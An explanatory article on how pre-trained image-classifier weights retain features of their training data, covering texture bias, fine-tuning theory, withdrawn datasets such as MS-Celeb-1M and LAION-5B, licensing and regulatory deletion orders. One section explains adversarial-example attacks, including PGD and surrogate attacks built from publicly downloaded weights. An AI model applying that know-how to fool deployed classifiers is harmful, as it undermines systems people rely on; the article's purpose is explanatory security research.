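# How pre-trained image-classifier weights keep the features of their training data, and what this means for adversarial attacks

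## What do pre-trained weights hold once the training images are gone?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". Most classifiers today are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights, which are set during training. Training on a large collection of images takes a lot of data and computing time, so research groups and companies publish the finished weights, known as pre-trained weights, for other developers to download and adapt to their own tasks. The file does not include the training images, and in some cases the publishers of those images have since taken them down. The network still processes every new picture according to what it learned from the training images, and attackers can download the weights too.

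### From pixels to classes

A colour photograph typically enters the network as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, green and blue brightness value, for a total of 150,528 numbers. Successive layers combine these numbers into features. A feature is a pattern in the input, such as an edge at a certain angle or a stretch of striped fur, that some direction in the network's internal activity responds to. The layers that turn an image into features make up the backbone. The last layer, the head, computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the features, and the class with the highest score is the network's prediction. ResNet-50, a standard test network in research, is a convolutional network (CNN), meaning it applies the same small filters at every position in the image. It reduces each picture to 2,048 feature values, from which its head computes 1,000 class scores.

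Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, write training as a minimisation:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \text{loss}(\theta, X_i, y_i)$$

Here $X_i$ is a training image, $y_i$ is its correct class and $\theta$ is the full set of weights. The loss increases as the network gets worse at predicting the correct class. For each small batch of images, the training software calculates which direction to change each weight to reduce the loss, then makes those changes. It saves $\theta$ at the end of training. Classifying a new photograph requires only $\theta$ and the photograph, so deleting the training images does not change the model's predictions.

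The weight file is far too small to store all the training images in full. ResNet-50 has 25.6 million weights, and the 1.2 million images it usually trains on contain about 180 billion pixel values at the network's input size, or roughly 7,000 per weight. The weights mostly keep regularities that helped to lower the loss, but they can also keep traces of single images. Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large Image Datasets*, cite work on face recognition in which some of the training faces could be extracted from accurate networks. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists membership inference (working out whether a given record was in the training set) and data reconstruction among the known attacks on trained models.

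### ImageNet and why its weights are everywhere

Pre-trained image weights usually come from ImageNet, a labelled collection of more than 14 million photographs in 21,841 categories. Earlier collections held between 9,000 and 131,000 images, according to Prabhu and Birhane. A yearly contest used a subset of ImageNet with 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. A University of Toronto team trained AlexNet, a network of 60 million weights, on this subset, and its success in 2012 turned the field towards deep learning. Larger source datasets have appeared since, some of which outsiders cannot inspect. Prabhu and Birhane single out JFT-300M, which has over 300 million images.

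People reuse pre-trained weights partly because they are easy to get. *Headless Horseman* (2020), a paper on attacks against adapted models, notes that standard pre-trained networks are available within PyTorch and TensorFlow, two common software libraries for building networks. The larger reason is accuracy. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) describes a researcher with a small, carefully checked set of animal photographs. The set has too few pictures to train an accurate enough model from random initial weights, so the researcher downloads a pre-trained model and adapts it. The paper reports that this had become standard practice, even for medical images, which look nothing like ImageNet's photographs, and for related tasks such as finding and outlining objects.

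### Three ways for the images to be gone

People use "removed" for three different events, and much confusion comes from running them together.

Training images can become unavailable when the publisher withdraws a dataset, as happened with the face collection MS-Celeb-1M. Nobody can download the collection from the official source any more, but the withdrawal did not change the weights that others had already trained on it.

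The training images can also be absent during adaptation, when a developer adapts the downloaded weights using their own images and none of the originals, even if the originals are still online. Most of the practical questions concern this case: why old features outlast the adaptation, whether they make the new model easier to attack, whether attacks carry over because of the shared weights, and which defences help. This case also covers what Salman and colleagues call bias transfer, in which a source model's bias persists after adaptation even though the new dataset lacks that bias.

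Unlearning means altering a trained model so that it behaves as if chosen data had never been in its training set. The natural comparison is with a model retrained without those data, and it is an open question whether the features disappear along with the data. A photographer who has a picture removed from a dataset gets only withdrawal, though she may well assume that models already trained on the picture have unlearned it.

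### Texture over shape

Pre-trained weights can carry a bias towards texture over shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested how people and four ImageNet-trained networks classify pictures in which an object's shape points to one class and its texture to another. They made 1,280 such pictures, including a cat with elephant skin, using style transfer, software that repaints one image with the surface patterns of a second. Among answers that matched either the shape's class or the texture's, people's matched the shape 95.9% of the time, while ResNet-50's matched the texture 77.9% of the time and AlexNet's 57.1%.

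Much of this preference for texture comes from the training data rather than the network's design. Geirhos and colleagues trained the same architecture on a version of ImageNet in which every photograph had been given the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class. The share of shape answers rose from 22% to 81%. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, got a similar shift without paintings. They traced part of the preference to random cropping, a routine step that trains the network on a random piece of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and so often removes the object's outline. Milder cropping, together with added colour distortion, blur, noise and longer training, raised ResNet-50's shape answers from 19.5% to 62.2% but lowered its ImageNet accuracy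 from 76.6% to 71.1%. They also found more shape information in the later layers than the network's answers reflected, so a backbone can evidently hold features that its original head makes little use of.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object to the test itself, because style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object and also transfers colour and bits of contour. The people in the original study also answered by clicking icons that were themselves silhouettes. Burgert and colleagues instead damaged one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy was left. With texture smoothed away, a standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy. When they cut the pictures into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the tiles, which wrecks local shape (parts and short contours), it kept only 28%,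 against 76% for people. The same architecture trained with a newer recipe kept 62%. They conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape. However, the shuffle did more damage than the smoothing. By the paper's own measures, smoothing leaves about half of the texture signal, while shuffling leaves less than a fifth of the shape signal. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that local shape matters than that texture doesn't.

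Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that people often disagree about which textures the 2018 images show. They built a new image set in which shape and texture appear separately and clearly, and scored networks by how high they ranked the correct class among all their possible labels. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.77 on the old test and 0.49 on the new one, meaning it preferred neither cue. But the new test measures how well a network uses each cue alone, with different classes for shape and for texture, so it doesn't show which cue a network follows when the two conflict.

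Ordinary photographs provide evidence on the other side. *Err on the Side of Texture* (Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel, 2024) sorted ImageNet pictures by texture and found accuracy differences of up to 66% between pictures with the dominant texture for their class and pictures with some other texture. This figure probably overstates the effect of texture, because the texture labels were based on comparing the network's output on each photograph with its output on pure texture images. A photograph that the network misclassifies is therefore likely to get an unusual texture label. The labels matched human judgement in 61% of cases, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

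The 2018 result has thus narrowed from a general fact about convolutional networks to a claim about ResNet-50s with standard ImageNet training, which rely on small-scale detail more than people do. How much more depends largely on the training recipe, and researchers still disagree on whether "texture" is the right word for this detail. A developer who downloads the weights also gets this reliance.

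### Adapting the weights to a new task

The source dataset is the data used for pre-training, and the target dataset is the data for the new task. The three main ways to adapt a pre-trained model to the target dataset differ in which weights can change.

In fixed-feature transfer, the developer throws away the old head, attaches a new one with the right number of classes and trains only that. *Headless Horseman* gives the formula

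$$\min_{\omega}\ \mathcal{L}(f(x;\phi), y;\omega)$$

in which $f$ is the backbone, $\phi$ its weights, which stay exactly as downloaded, $\omega$ the weights of the new head and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss. For a ten-class task on ResNet-50 the new head has 20,490 weights, against some 23.5 million in the frozen backbone. That can be enough for a usable classifier. With an ImageNet ResNet-50 frozen in this way, *Headless Horseman* reports 77.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs in ten classes.

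Full fine-tuning also starts with a new head but lets every weight change. It differs from training from scratch in that the weights outside the head start at their downloaded values.

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning freezes the backbone and trains small added modules, usually along with a new head. Adapters are small layers inserted between the frozen ones. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices, $BA$, to it. A 768 × 768 matrix $W$ contains 589,824 numbers, but LoRA at rank 8 trains only the 12,288 numbers in $B$ and $A$.

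### Adversarial examples and their limit

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a model misclassifies it. Mądry and colleagues write the attack as the training problem with the roles exchanged. The weights now stay fixed, and the attacker searches for a change $\delta$ to the picture that makes the loss as large as possible:

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\ \text{loss}(\theta, X_i + \delta, y_i), \qquad \Delta = \{\delta : \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon\}$$

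The condition on the right caps the change to any single value at $\varepsilon$. Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software usually rescales these to between 0 and 1, so one brightness level is 1/255. If $\varepsilon$ is 8/255, each value can change by at most 8 levels, so a red value of 200 can end up anywhere from 192 to 208. That is a change of about 3% of the full range in either direction, which is hard to see in a photograph.

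Such a small limit is enough, though, because all 150,528 values can change at once. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. An attacker who shifts every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the score will raise it by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. The effects of thousands of invisible changes add up, whereas those of random noise of the same strength mostly cancel out. Deep networks are not linear, but Mądry and colleagues relay a hypothesis that they are nearly linear around any given image. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, changes the image in small steps, recomputes the best direction after each one and clips the image back inside the limit whenever a step exceeds it.

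Accuracy under attack is hard to interpret without the perturbation limit. *Headless Horseman* tested a small network trained on CIFAR-10 against PGD attacks computed on a second network of the same design. Accuracy was about 86% at a limit of 1/255, 67% at 2/255, 35% at 4/255 and 11% at 8/255.

The attack success rate is the share of inputs on which an attack causes an error, but papers count it differently. Salman and colleagues count only images that the classifier got right before the attack. Including images it already got wrong makes the attack look stronger than it is. Most attacks compute a new $\delta$ for each image, but a universal perturbation is a single change that causes errors on most images when added to them. Some attacks exploit non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the class well on ordinary images but indicate a different class after a tiny change to the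 image.

What an attacker can compute depends on what they know about the system. NIST defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture and training data. Many papers assume only that the attacker knows the architecture and weights, which are enough to solve the maximisation above directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works internally and can at most submit images and read the outputs. Such an attacker can use a surrogate attack, which means computing the perturbation on a different model, the surrogate, and then trying it on the target. If it succeeds there, this is called attack transfer, which is unrelated to transfer learning, the general name for adapting pre-trained weights.

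Public weights give an attacker a level of knowledge between white-box and black-box, which NIST calls gray-box. An attacker who correctly guesses which weights a developer started from has an exact copy of the original backbone and lacks only the new head, the target dataset and any changes made during adaptation. The attacker can then use the downloaded network as the surrogate. NIST warns that relying on pre-trained models makes organisations more vulnerable, whether they use the models directly or fine-tune them first.

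## What happened to trained models when image datasets were withdrawn?

Since 2019, the publishers of several large image collections have withdrawn all or part of them, usually after outsiders found slurs among the labels or pictures of people who had never agreed to be included. Developers who had already trained networks on the images kept the weights. Of the later research uses of one face collection that a Princeton team found, nearly half relied on such weights rather than the photographs.

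### What the publishers took down

MS-Celeb-1M was a Microsoft collection of about 10 million photographs of nearly 100,000 people, published in 2016 for training face recognition. Face-recognition networks use the same kind of backbone as other image classifiers, and developers often train them as classifiers with one class per person. Microsoft had gathered the pictures from the web without asking anyone, and the "celebrities" included journalists and a former US consumer-protection official. Microsoft removed the collection in April 2019, days after the Financial Times reported which companies were using it, explaining that "the research challenge is over" (The Irish Times, *Microsoft quietly deletes largest public face recognition data set*). Copies were already circulating. Harvey, whose investigation led to the newspaper report, found the files on a file-sharing site that June (*Microsoft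 Celeb*, 2021). In November 2019, Microsoft researchers posted a paper that used the collection for pre-training.

Duke University took down DukeMTMC on 25 April 2019. The dataset held more than 2 million video frames of around 2,000 students, filmed by eight cameras on campus one day in March 2014. The university's ethics board had approved filming in a defined indoor space, with the data available only on request. But the researchers filmed outdoors and put the data on a public website, according to The Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students’ faces* (2019). Carlo Tomasi, the professor in charge, apologised in *Video analysis research at Duke*, a letter to the same newspaper. He wrote that posters around the area had told people how to have their data erased, and that nobody had asked.

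80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures from search engines, went offline at the end of June 2020. Its creators at MIT and New York University had taken the labels automatically from a database of English nouns that included slurs, and Prabhu and Birhane drew attention to the offensive labels. VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* reports nearly 2,000 images under a single racial slur. The creators doubted that anyone could clean so many tiny pictures by hand. Unlike Microsoft and Duke, they asked people to stop using the dataset and delete their copies. CIFAR-10, a hand-labelled subset of Tiny Images on which many attack papers test their methods, is still in everyday use.

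ImageNet lost only some of its categories. Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairer Datasets*, reviewed the 2,832 categories that described people and judged 1,593 unsafe as labels. According to The Art Newspaper (2019), 438 of these were offensive in any context and 1,155 in some contexts. The team also objected to categories that no photograph can show, such as "philanthropist". ImageNet (2021) announced that it had removed 2,702 person categories from the full dataset. The 1,000 classes used in the yearly contest did not change, though there is an optional version with blurred faces. Most standard ImageNet weights come from those 1,000 classes, so the removal did not affect their training data.

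LAION-5B was far larger, a list of 5.85 billion web links to captioned images. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list included links to more than a thousand verified images of child sexual abuse, and LAION, the German non-profit that had compiled it, withdrew the whole list. In August 2024 LAION published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 2,236 suspect links removed. By then other groups had used all or part of the original list to train models, including OpenCLIP, a family of image-and-text models whose backbones developers often adapt into classifiers.

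In October 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported that NudeNet, a dataset of about 700,000 pictures for training classifiers to detect nudity, contained images of known abuse victims. The file-sharing site Academic Torrents removed the dataset.

### How much use continued

*Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) studied what withdrawing datasets had achieved. The team chose the two most cited withdrawn datasets, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, from a list of 54 face and person datasets. They added Labeled Faces in the Wild, which dates from 2007 and was still available, to follow one dataset over a longer period. Because researchers often use such datasets indirectly, the team first searched the literature for datasets that reuse or relabel the original images and for models pre-trained on them. They found 35 derived datasets and six classes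 of pre-trained model, all six commonly trained on MS-Celeb-1M.

Next they used Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, to list the papers that cited any of the three datasets or their better-known derivatives. The lists held about 1,400 papers for each withdrawn dataset and 7,700 for Labeled Faces in the Wild. They sampled one in five papers for the withdrawn datasets and 400 for Labeled Faces in the Wild, spreading the sample over the years of publication. Peng then recorded whether each of the 946 sampled papers had used a dataset or only cited it, and in which form. The sample contained the following uses in papers published in 2020, the year after both withdrawals.

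| Form of use in 2020 | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 11 | 1 |
| Derived dataset | 17 | 72 |
| Pre-trained model | 26 | 0 |
| Total | 54 | 73 |

Scaled up from a fifth of the papers, that is roughly 270 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 365 of DukeMTMC in one year.

The two datasets stayed in use in different ways. Of the 73 uses of DukeMTMC, 63 were through DukeMTMC-ReID, a set of cropped pedestrian pictures for recognising the same person on different cameras. Duke's takedown had not affected this set, and the team found no available models pre-trained on DukeMTMC. In *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, the same researchers had earlier counted 135 papers that used the footage after the takedown, at least 116 of them through derived datasets. In principle, taking down the derived datasets as well could have stopped this. But 26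 of the 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M were through pre-trained models, which would have kept working even if every copy of the photographs had been deleted.

The count does not measure how many researchers knowingly ignored the withdrawal, because a paper that appeared in 2020 may describe work from before April 2019, or its authors may never have heard of the withdrawal. The withdrawals may also have reduced use by some unknown amount, since there is no comparison with similar datasets that stayed online. The team calls its figures lower bounds, because the search engine misses some papers and the list of derivatives was incomplete. The figures for pre-trained models could also be too high, because the six model classes were commonly, but not always, trained on MS-Celeb-1M, and a paper that names one of them may have used weights from another dataset. Papers are often vague about this, and in 42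 of 446 cases Peng could not establish which dataset, if any, the researchers had used.

The study covers published research, so its largest gap is commercial use. A company that builds a product on downloaded face weights has no reason to write a paper about it.

### Why the weights stay in circulation

Peng and colleagues also searched the code-sharing site GitHub for models pre-trained on MS-Celeb-1M. They found 21 repositories that had released such models, and 20 of them still offered the models in 2021, two years after Microsoft had removed the images. The software libraries Keras and MXNet, like PyTorch, let developers download ImageNet weights with a single line of code.

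Licences have done little to slow this down. Microsoft's terms for MS-Celeb-1M allowed only non-commercial research and prohibited people from passing on the dataset or its derivatives, but the terms went offline with the official site. Only three of the 21 repositories repeated the non-commercial condition. Peng and colleagues describe the other 18 as released under commercial licences, but only nine had licences that permit commercial use. The other nine had no licence, which under ordinary copyright rules gives a downloader no permission at all. ImageNet's terms also restrict the images to non-commercial research and education. Of 12 repositories with ImageNet weights, three kept that restriction, six had permissive licences and three had none.

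The law is unsettled on whether conditions on the use of images also apply to models trained on them, and the dataset licences in the study were unclear about this. The team found 14 online discussions in which developers asked about it. A PyTorch representative replied that, according to the project's lawyers, the weights might be "derivative enough to be ok for commercial use", but would not give an official answer. A Keras representative said that weights in general have their own licence. Peng and colleagues call this a potential loophole, because a company that trained on ImageNet for a commercial product would fairly clearly break the terms, but it can get much the same result by downloading the finished weights. They stress that their evidence on actual business practice is anecdotal.

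Weights trained on a dataset before it was cleaned are still easy to find. In mid-2026 Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing models, offered Google's *vit-base-patch16-224-in21k*, a base-sized Vision Transformer trained on 14 million ImageNet pictures in 21,843 classes. Without its 2,702 person categories, ImageNet has only about 19,100 classes, so the model was almost certainly trained on the version that still included them. Its licence permits commercial use. Other users also make copies. ANEForge's *ViT-Base (patch16-224)*, on the same site, is an exact duplicate of a closely related Google model and would remain if Google deleted the original.

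For MS-Celeb-1M, the recent evidence is less direct. In 2024, InsightFace, an open-source face-recognition project, listed a cleaned version of the collection among its training data and pointed users to its pre-trained models. According to its page *Enterprise Face & Person AI*, it still offered pre-trained models in 2026, free for academic research and under a paid licence for businesses. UniFace, a separate package that includes several InsightFace models, carries a warning that the research-only condition also covers models the software downloads automatically. But InsightFace has also used other face collections, so the models it sells may not derive from MS-Celeb-1M.

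Some of the withdrawn images have also survived. In May 2026, Academic Torrents' *Duke MTMC Dataset* page still listed the cropped pedestrian pictures from Duke.

Conferences have tried to discourage such use. NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the Peng study, tells authors in its code of ethics to avoid datasets that their creators have taken down, except to audit or criticise them, and refers them to a list of deprecated datasets. This guidance is clearer than what Microsoft or Duke gave, but it works less well for weights, because an author who starts from a downloaded model may not know which images it was trained on.

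Withdrawal can also make inherited features harder to investigate. A developer who suspects that a downloaded backbone relies on a quirk of its training images would normally inspect those images, but may have no legitimate way to do so once the official copy is gone. An attacker can still exploit the quirk using only the weights.

### Orders to delete the model itself

Authorities can go further than a publisher and require a company to delete a model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) did so in its 2021 order against Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had used its customers' pictures to develop face recognition. The order gave the company 90 days to delete any models or algorithms developed even partly with biometric information from users of its app. In 2023 the FTC reached a similar settlement with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used face recognition in its shops. Rite Aid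 had to delete the photographs and any models derived from them, and to tell third parties that had received them to do the same. Deletion is more drastic than unlearning, which would keep the model.

Under European guidance, the treatment of a trained model depends on whether it still contains personal data. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data from it or obtain such data through queries. If a developer trained a model unlawfully, regulators may order the developer to erase the dataset or the model. The Board expects a company that deploys someone else's model to make an appropriate check on how the developer obtained the data.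 But if the model is anonymous, the Board does not consider its later use unlawful merely because the training was.

That exception could matter a great deal for image classifiers. A face-recognition network would fail the test if someone could recover training faces from it, but a backbone that responds to fur, edges and wheels might well pass. Its publisher could then lawfully keep distributing it with all its old features and weaknesses. The test under privacy law is whether the weights reveal anything about a person, which has little to do with whether an attacker can exploit them. Deletion orders work best when one company holds all the copies. If thousands of developers have already downloaded the weights, a regulator would have to find every copy.

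## Why does fine-tuning leave old features in place?

Fine-tuning a downloaded backbone changes its weights only in response to errors on the target pictures. Features that those pictures never activate therefore stay as they were. For a linear classifier, this follows exactly from the gradient formula. In a deep network it holds only approximately, and how well depends on the learning rate, the new head and the target pictures.

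### The linear case

Salman and colleagues use a linear classifier to explain how a source model's bias can survive adaptation. Its score is a weighted sum of the input values, $w \cdot x$, and the sign of the score decides between two classes. Suppose the developer trains it on target inputs $x_i$ with correct answers $y_i$, using the squared loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2$. The gradient for one example is

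$$\nabla_w = (w \cdot x_i - y_i)\,x_i$$

The part in brackets is a single number, the error, so the gradient is just the input multiplied by a number. The logistic loss, which is more common for classification, puts a different number in the brackets, but the gradient is still a multiple of the input. Every training step therefore adds some multiple of a target input to the weights. After any number of steps,

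$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{source}} + c_1 x_1 + c_2 x_2 + \dots + c_n x_n$$

for some numbers $c_1$ to $c_n$. Now take a pattern $v$ at right angles to every target input, so that $v \cdot x_i = 0$ for all of them. Multiplying both sides by $v$ gives $v \cdot w_{\text{new}} = v \cdot w_{\text{source}}$, so the classifier responds to $v$ exactly as strongly as it did before fine-tuning. In mathematical terms, the weights can move only within the span of the target inputs, which is the set of all sums of their multiples.

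In a small example, the source weights are (1, 1, 2), and the two target inputs are (1, 0, 0), with correct answer −1, and (2, 1, 0), with correct answer +1. The source weights give the first input a score of +1, which is 2 too high, so the gradient is (2, 0, 0). With a step size of 0.1, the weights become (0.8, 1, 2). The second input then scores 2.6 instead of 1, and the next step changes the weights to (0.48, 0.84, 2). Training eventually converges to (−1, 3, 2), which gives the correct answer for both inputs. The third weight stays at 2 throughout because the third coordinate of both inputs is 0.

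The developer would not notice anything wrong, because the third weight has no effect on any input whose third coordinate is 0. But someone can flip the class of the input (1, 0, 0) by adding 0.6 to its third coordinate, which raises the score from −1 to −1 + 2 × 0.6 = +0.2. A classifier trained on the same two examples from weights of zero ends up with weights (−1, 3, 0), so its score for this input stays at −1 whatever the third coordinate is. Both classifiers fit the target data perfectly. The data do not determine the third weight, so it keeps its starting value.

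Small image datasets leave much of a classifier's response undetermined. With 5,000 target pictures of 150,528 values each, at least 145,528 independent directions are at right angles to all of the pictures. However, a recognisable pattern rarely lies entirely within those directions. A yellow disc, for example, will overlap a little with any yellow object in the target pictures, and training can change the classifier's response to the overlapping part.

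Weight decay, a routine setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, reduces the old weight very slowly, even though nothing in the target data would push it back up. Each step multiplies the weight by one minus the product of the step size and the decay setting. With a step size of 0.01 and a decay of 0.0001, that factor is 0.999999, so 10,000 steps shrink the old weight by about 1%, from 2 to 1.98. The altered input still scores about +0.19. Halving the weight would take about 693,000 steps. Decay can be even slower in practice. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026), a study of fine-tuned ImageNet classifiers, used the same decay setting with a step size of at most 0.0001 once all the weights could change. At that step size, 10,000 steps would remove at most 0.01% of the weight.

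That study used AdamW, a training algorithm that rescales the gradient separately for each weight. The rescaled gradient is no longer a multiple of the input, so the span argument is exact only for plain gradient descent. AdamW would make no difference in the small example, because the third weight's gradient is zero and stays zero after rescaling. It could make a difference for a pattern spread over many pixels.

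### What changes in a deep network

In a deep network, each layer's weights multiply the previous layer's output. The update to a layer is therefore a sum of multiples of that layer's inputs, so the span argument applies to each layer separately. If no target picture produces activity along some direction in a layer's input, the update leaves that layer's weights unchanged along that direction. But the earlier layers also change during fine-tuning, so a direction that starts with no activity may gain some later.

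The span argument is even weaker for convolutional layers. The first filters in ResNet-50 cover 7 by 7 pixels in three colours, or 147 values, and the network applies them at more than 12,000 positions in a single picture. Patches from a handful of target pictures will almost certainly vary in all 147 dimensions, so the argument doesn't guarantee that any part of these filters stays exactly the same. If the filters survive fine-tuning, it is mainly because the updates are small.

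Updates to the backbone tend to be small because developers often train the new head first, then unfreeze the backbone and use a lower learning rate. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* trained the head alone for five epochs (passes through the training set) at a learning rate of 0.001, and then the whole network at a tenth of that rate or less. By the time the backbone can change, the head has already done much of the fitting. Every gradient in the backbone is proportional to the remaining output error, so the gradients are small when the head already fits well.

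If the weights move only a little, the network behaves almost like a linear model of its weights. Writing $\theta_0$ for the weights at the start of fine-tuning, its output for a picture $x$ is approximately

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0) \cdot (\theta - \theta_0)$$

The span argument then applies again, with the gradient vector $\nabla_\theta f(x_i;\theta_0)$ taking the place of the target input $x_i$. Let $K(a,b)$ be the product of the gradient vectors for pictures $a$ and $b$, which measures how similar the two pictures are to this network. Fine-tuning changes the effect of adding a pattern $v$ to a picture $x$ by

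$$\sum_i c_i \left[ K(x+v,\,x_i) - K(x,\,x_i) \right]$$

If adding the pattern does not change how similar the picture is to the target pictures, this sum is zero and the pattern has the same effect as before. In the linear classifier, $K(a,b)$ is $a \cdot b$, so the bracket reduces to $v \cdot x_i$ and we get the earlier result.

When training barely changes a network's features, researchers say the network is in the lazy regime. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes the extreme case, an infinitely wide network whose weights barely move during training and whose features are essentially frozen. In the rich regime, also called feature learning, the features adapt to the task. This can greatly reduce the number of examples needed when the original features suit the task badly. The size of the initial weights, the learning rate and the width of the layers together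 determine which regime a very wide network is in. Fixed-feature transfer is lazy because it deliberately freezes the features, while full fine-tuning can fall anywhere between the two extremes.

Rich training can preserve old features, though. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) studies small networks whose hidden layer trains a thousand times more slowly than the output layer. It compares this method with L2-SP, which penalises moving weights away from their pre-trained values. In the paper's version of L2-SP, hidden units that start near zero can learn almost any new feature with little penalty. A network with spare units can therefore add features for the new task and keep the old ones.

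### Why a new head picks up old features

A surviving feature affects the classifier only if the head uses it. In the linear example, the old weight affected the output directly because it was part of the classifier. In a deep network, the new head starts with small random weights, and by the span argument it learns nothing about a feature that never responds to a target picture. Such a feature therefore has little effect on the new classifier. Many old features will respond to some target pictures, however, because features such as striped fur or a round outline are rarely specific to one class.

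Training the head then favours the features that respond most strongly. Suppose two features predict the correct class equally well on the target pictures, but the one from pre-training responds ten times as strongly. The gradient for a head weight is the error times the feature's value, so the weight on the old feature grows ten times as fast. Its contribution to the score, which is the weight times the value, grows a hundred times as fast.

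*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) works this out for a diagonal linear network, a model simple enough to solve exactly. Each input coordinate $x_d$ has its own hidden weight $w_d$ and output weight $v_d$, so its effective weight is $\beta_d = w_d v_d$. (The full model has a positive and a negative copy of each pair, which lets the effective weight start at zero and take either sign.) The network first learns a source task. The researchers then keep the hidden weights, reset the output weights to a chosen size and train both layers on the target task. The hidden weights correspond to the backbone and the output weights to the new head.

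Many sets of effective weights can fit a small target dataset perfectly. Anguita and colleagues prove that fine-tuning finds the set with the lowest total penalty, and that the penalty for using a coordinate depends on how much pre-training used it. With small initial weights (a scale of 0.001, equal in both layers) and output weights reset to zero, their formula gives a penalty of 0.23 for a weight of 1 on a coordinate that had a weight of 1 after pre-training. The same weight on a coordinate that pre-training did not use has a penalty of 2.95, about 13 times as much. If an old cue and a new one both predict the target labels, fine-tuning will put most of the weight on the old one.

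The balance between old and new features depends on the overall size of the weights before pre-training, the relative size of the two layers' weights at that point, and the size of the reset output weights. Different combinations of these produce four regimes.

| Regime | What fine-tuning does | Target task it suits best |
|---|---|---|
| Lazy, dependent on pre-training | Reuses the old features with little change | One that uses the same features as the source task |
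| Rich, dependent on pre-training | Reuses old features but concentrates on a few | One that uses a small part of the source features |
| Rich, independent of pre-training | Picks out a few useful features, old or new | One that uses different features |
| Lazy, independent of pre-training | Spreads weight over many features, old or new | None of these three |

No setting gives the full benefit of both reuse and new learning. Anguita and colleagues measure the preference for few features on a scale from 1 (strong) to 2 (none), and the dependence on pre-training on a scale from 0 (none) to −1 (as strong as possible). They prove that the two numbers always add up to at least 1. A network that depends on pre-training as much as possible, at −1, must therefore score 2 for the preference for few features, which means it cannot single out the few that the new task needs. In this model, two of the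 three settings are fixed before pre-training starts, so a developer who downloads pre-trained weights directly controls only the size of the new head's weights.

To test whether real networks behave the same way, the team pre-trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs. They then fine-tuned it on the other two classes, and repeated this with fifty random choices of classes. Accuracy on the new classes improved when the early layers' initial weights were made smaller relative to those of the last layers, and fell when the initial weights were larger throughout the network. A smaller new head also helped when there was a moderate number of pictures of the new classes. With the settings that helped, the final layer's features varied in fewer independent directions after fine-tuning than before, and nearly all of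 those directions were already present after pre-training, so the network had learned the new task mostly by selecting from its old features.

The effect of smaller early layers also appeared when the team fine-tuned on pictures of house numbers, used a different training algorithm or split the classes 60 to 40. But individual settings did not always rank in the same order, and the experiments did not control how many features the source and target tasks shared. The team measured accuracy on the new task and the structure of the final layer, so the results don't show what happened to old features that weren't useful for the two new classes.

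### Which parts of the network move

*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) traces the idea that early layers carry over best to Yosinski and colleagues, who showed in 2014 that the early layers of convolutional networks learn general features while later layers are more specific to their task. In 2020 Neyshabur and colleagues found that pre-training helps through both the reuse of features and simple statistics of the source data. They also found that the weights stay in the same basin after fine-tuning, as *TLDChoiceNet* (Ning and Braza, 2026) notes. A basin is a region of low loss in which one can move from one set of weights to another without crossing a high barrier.

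Billa tested the depth pattern much more widely, but only in language models. In 189 of 190 ordinary fine-tuning runs, the internal activity changed more near the output than near the input. The final layer accounted for 42% of the total change in BERT-base and 99% in GPT-2. Later layers tend to receive larger updates, which could by itself explain the pattern, so Billa rescaled every update to change each layer's weights by the same proportion. The pattern clearly survived in 12 of 20 combinations of model and training objective and mostly disappeared or reversed in the rest. The larger updates therefore explain part of the pattern, but in many models something else contributes too.

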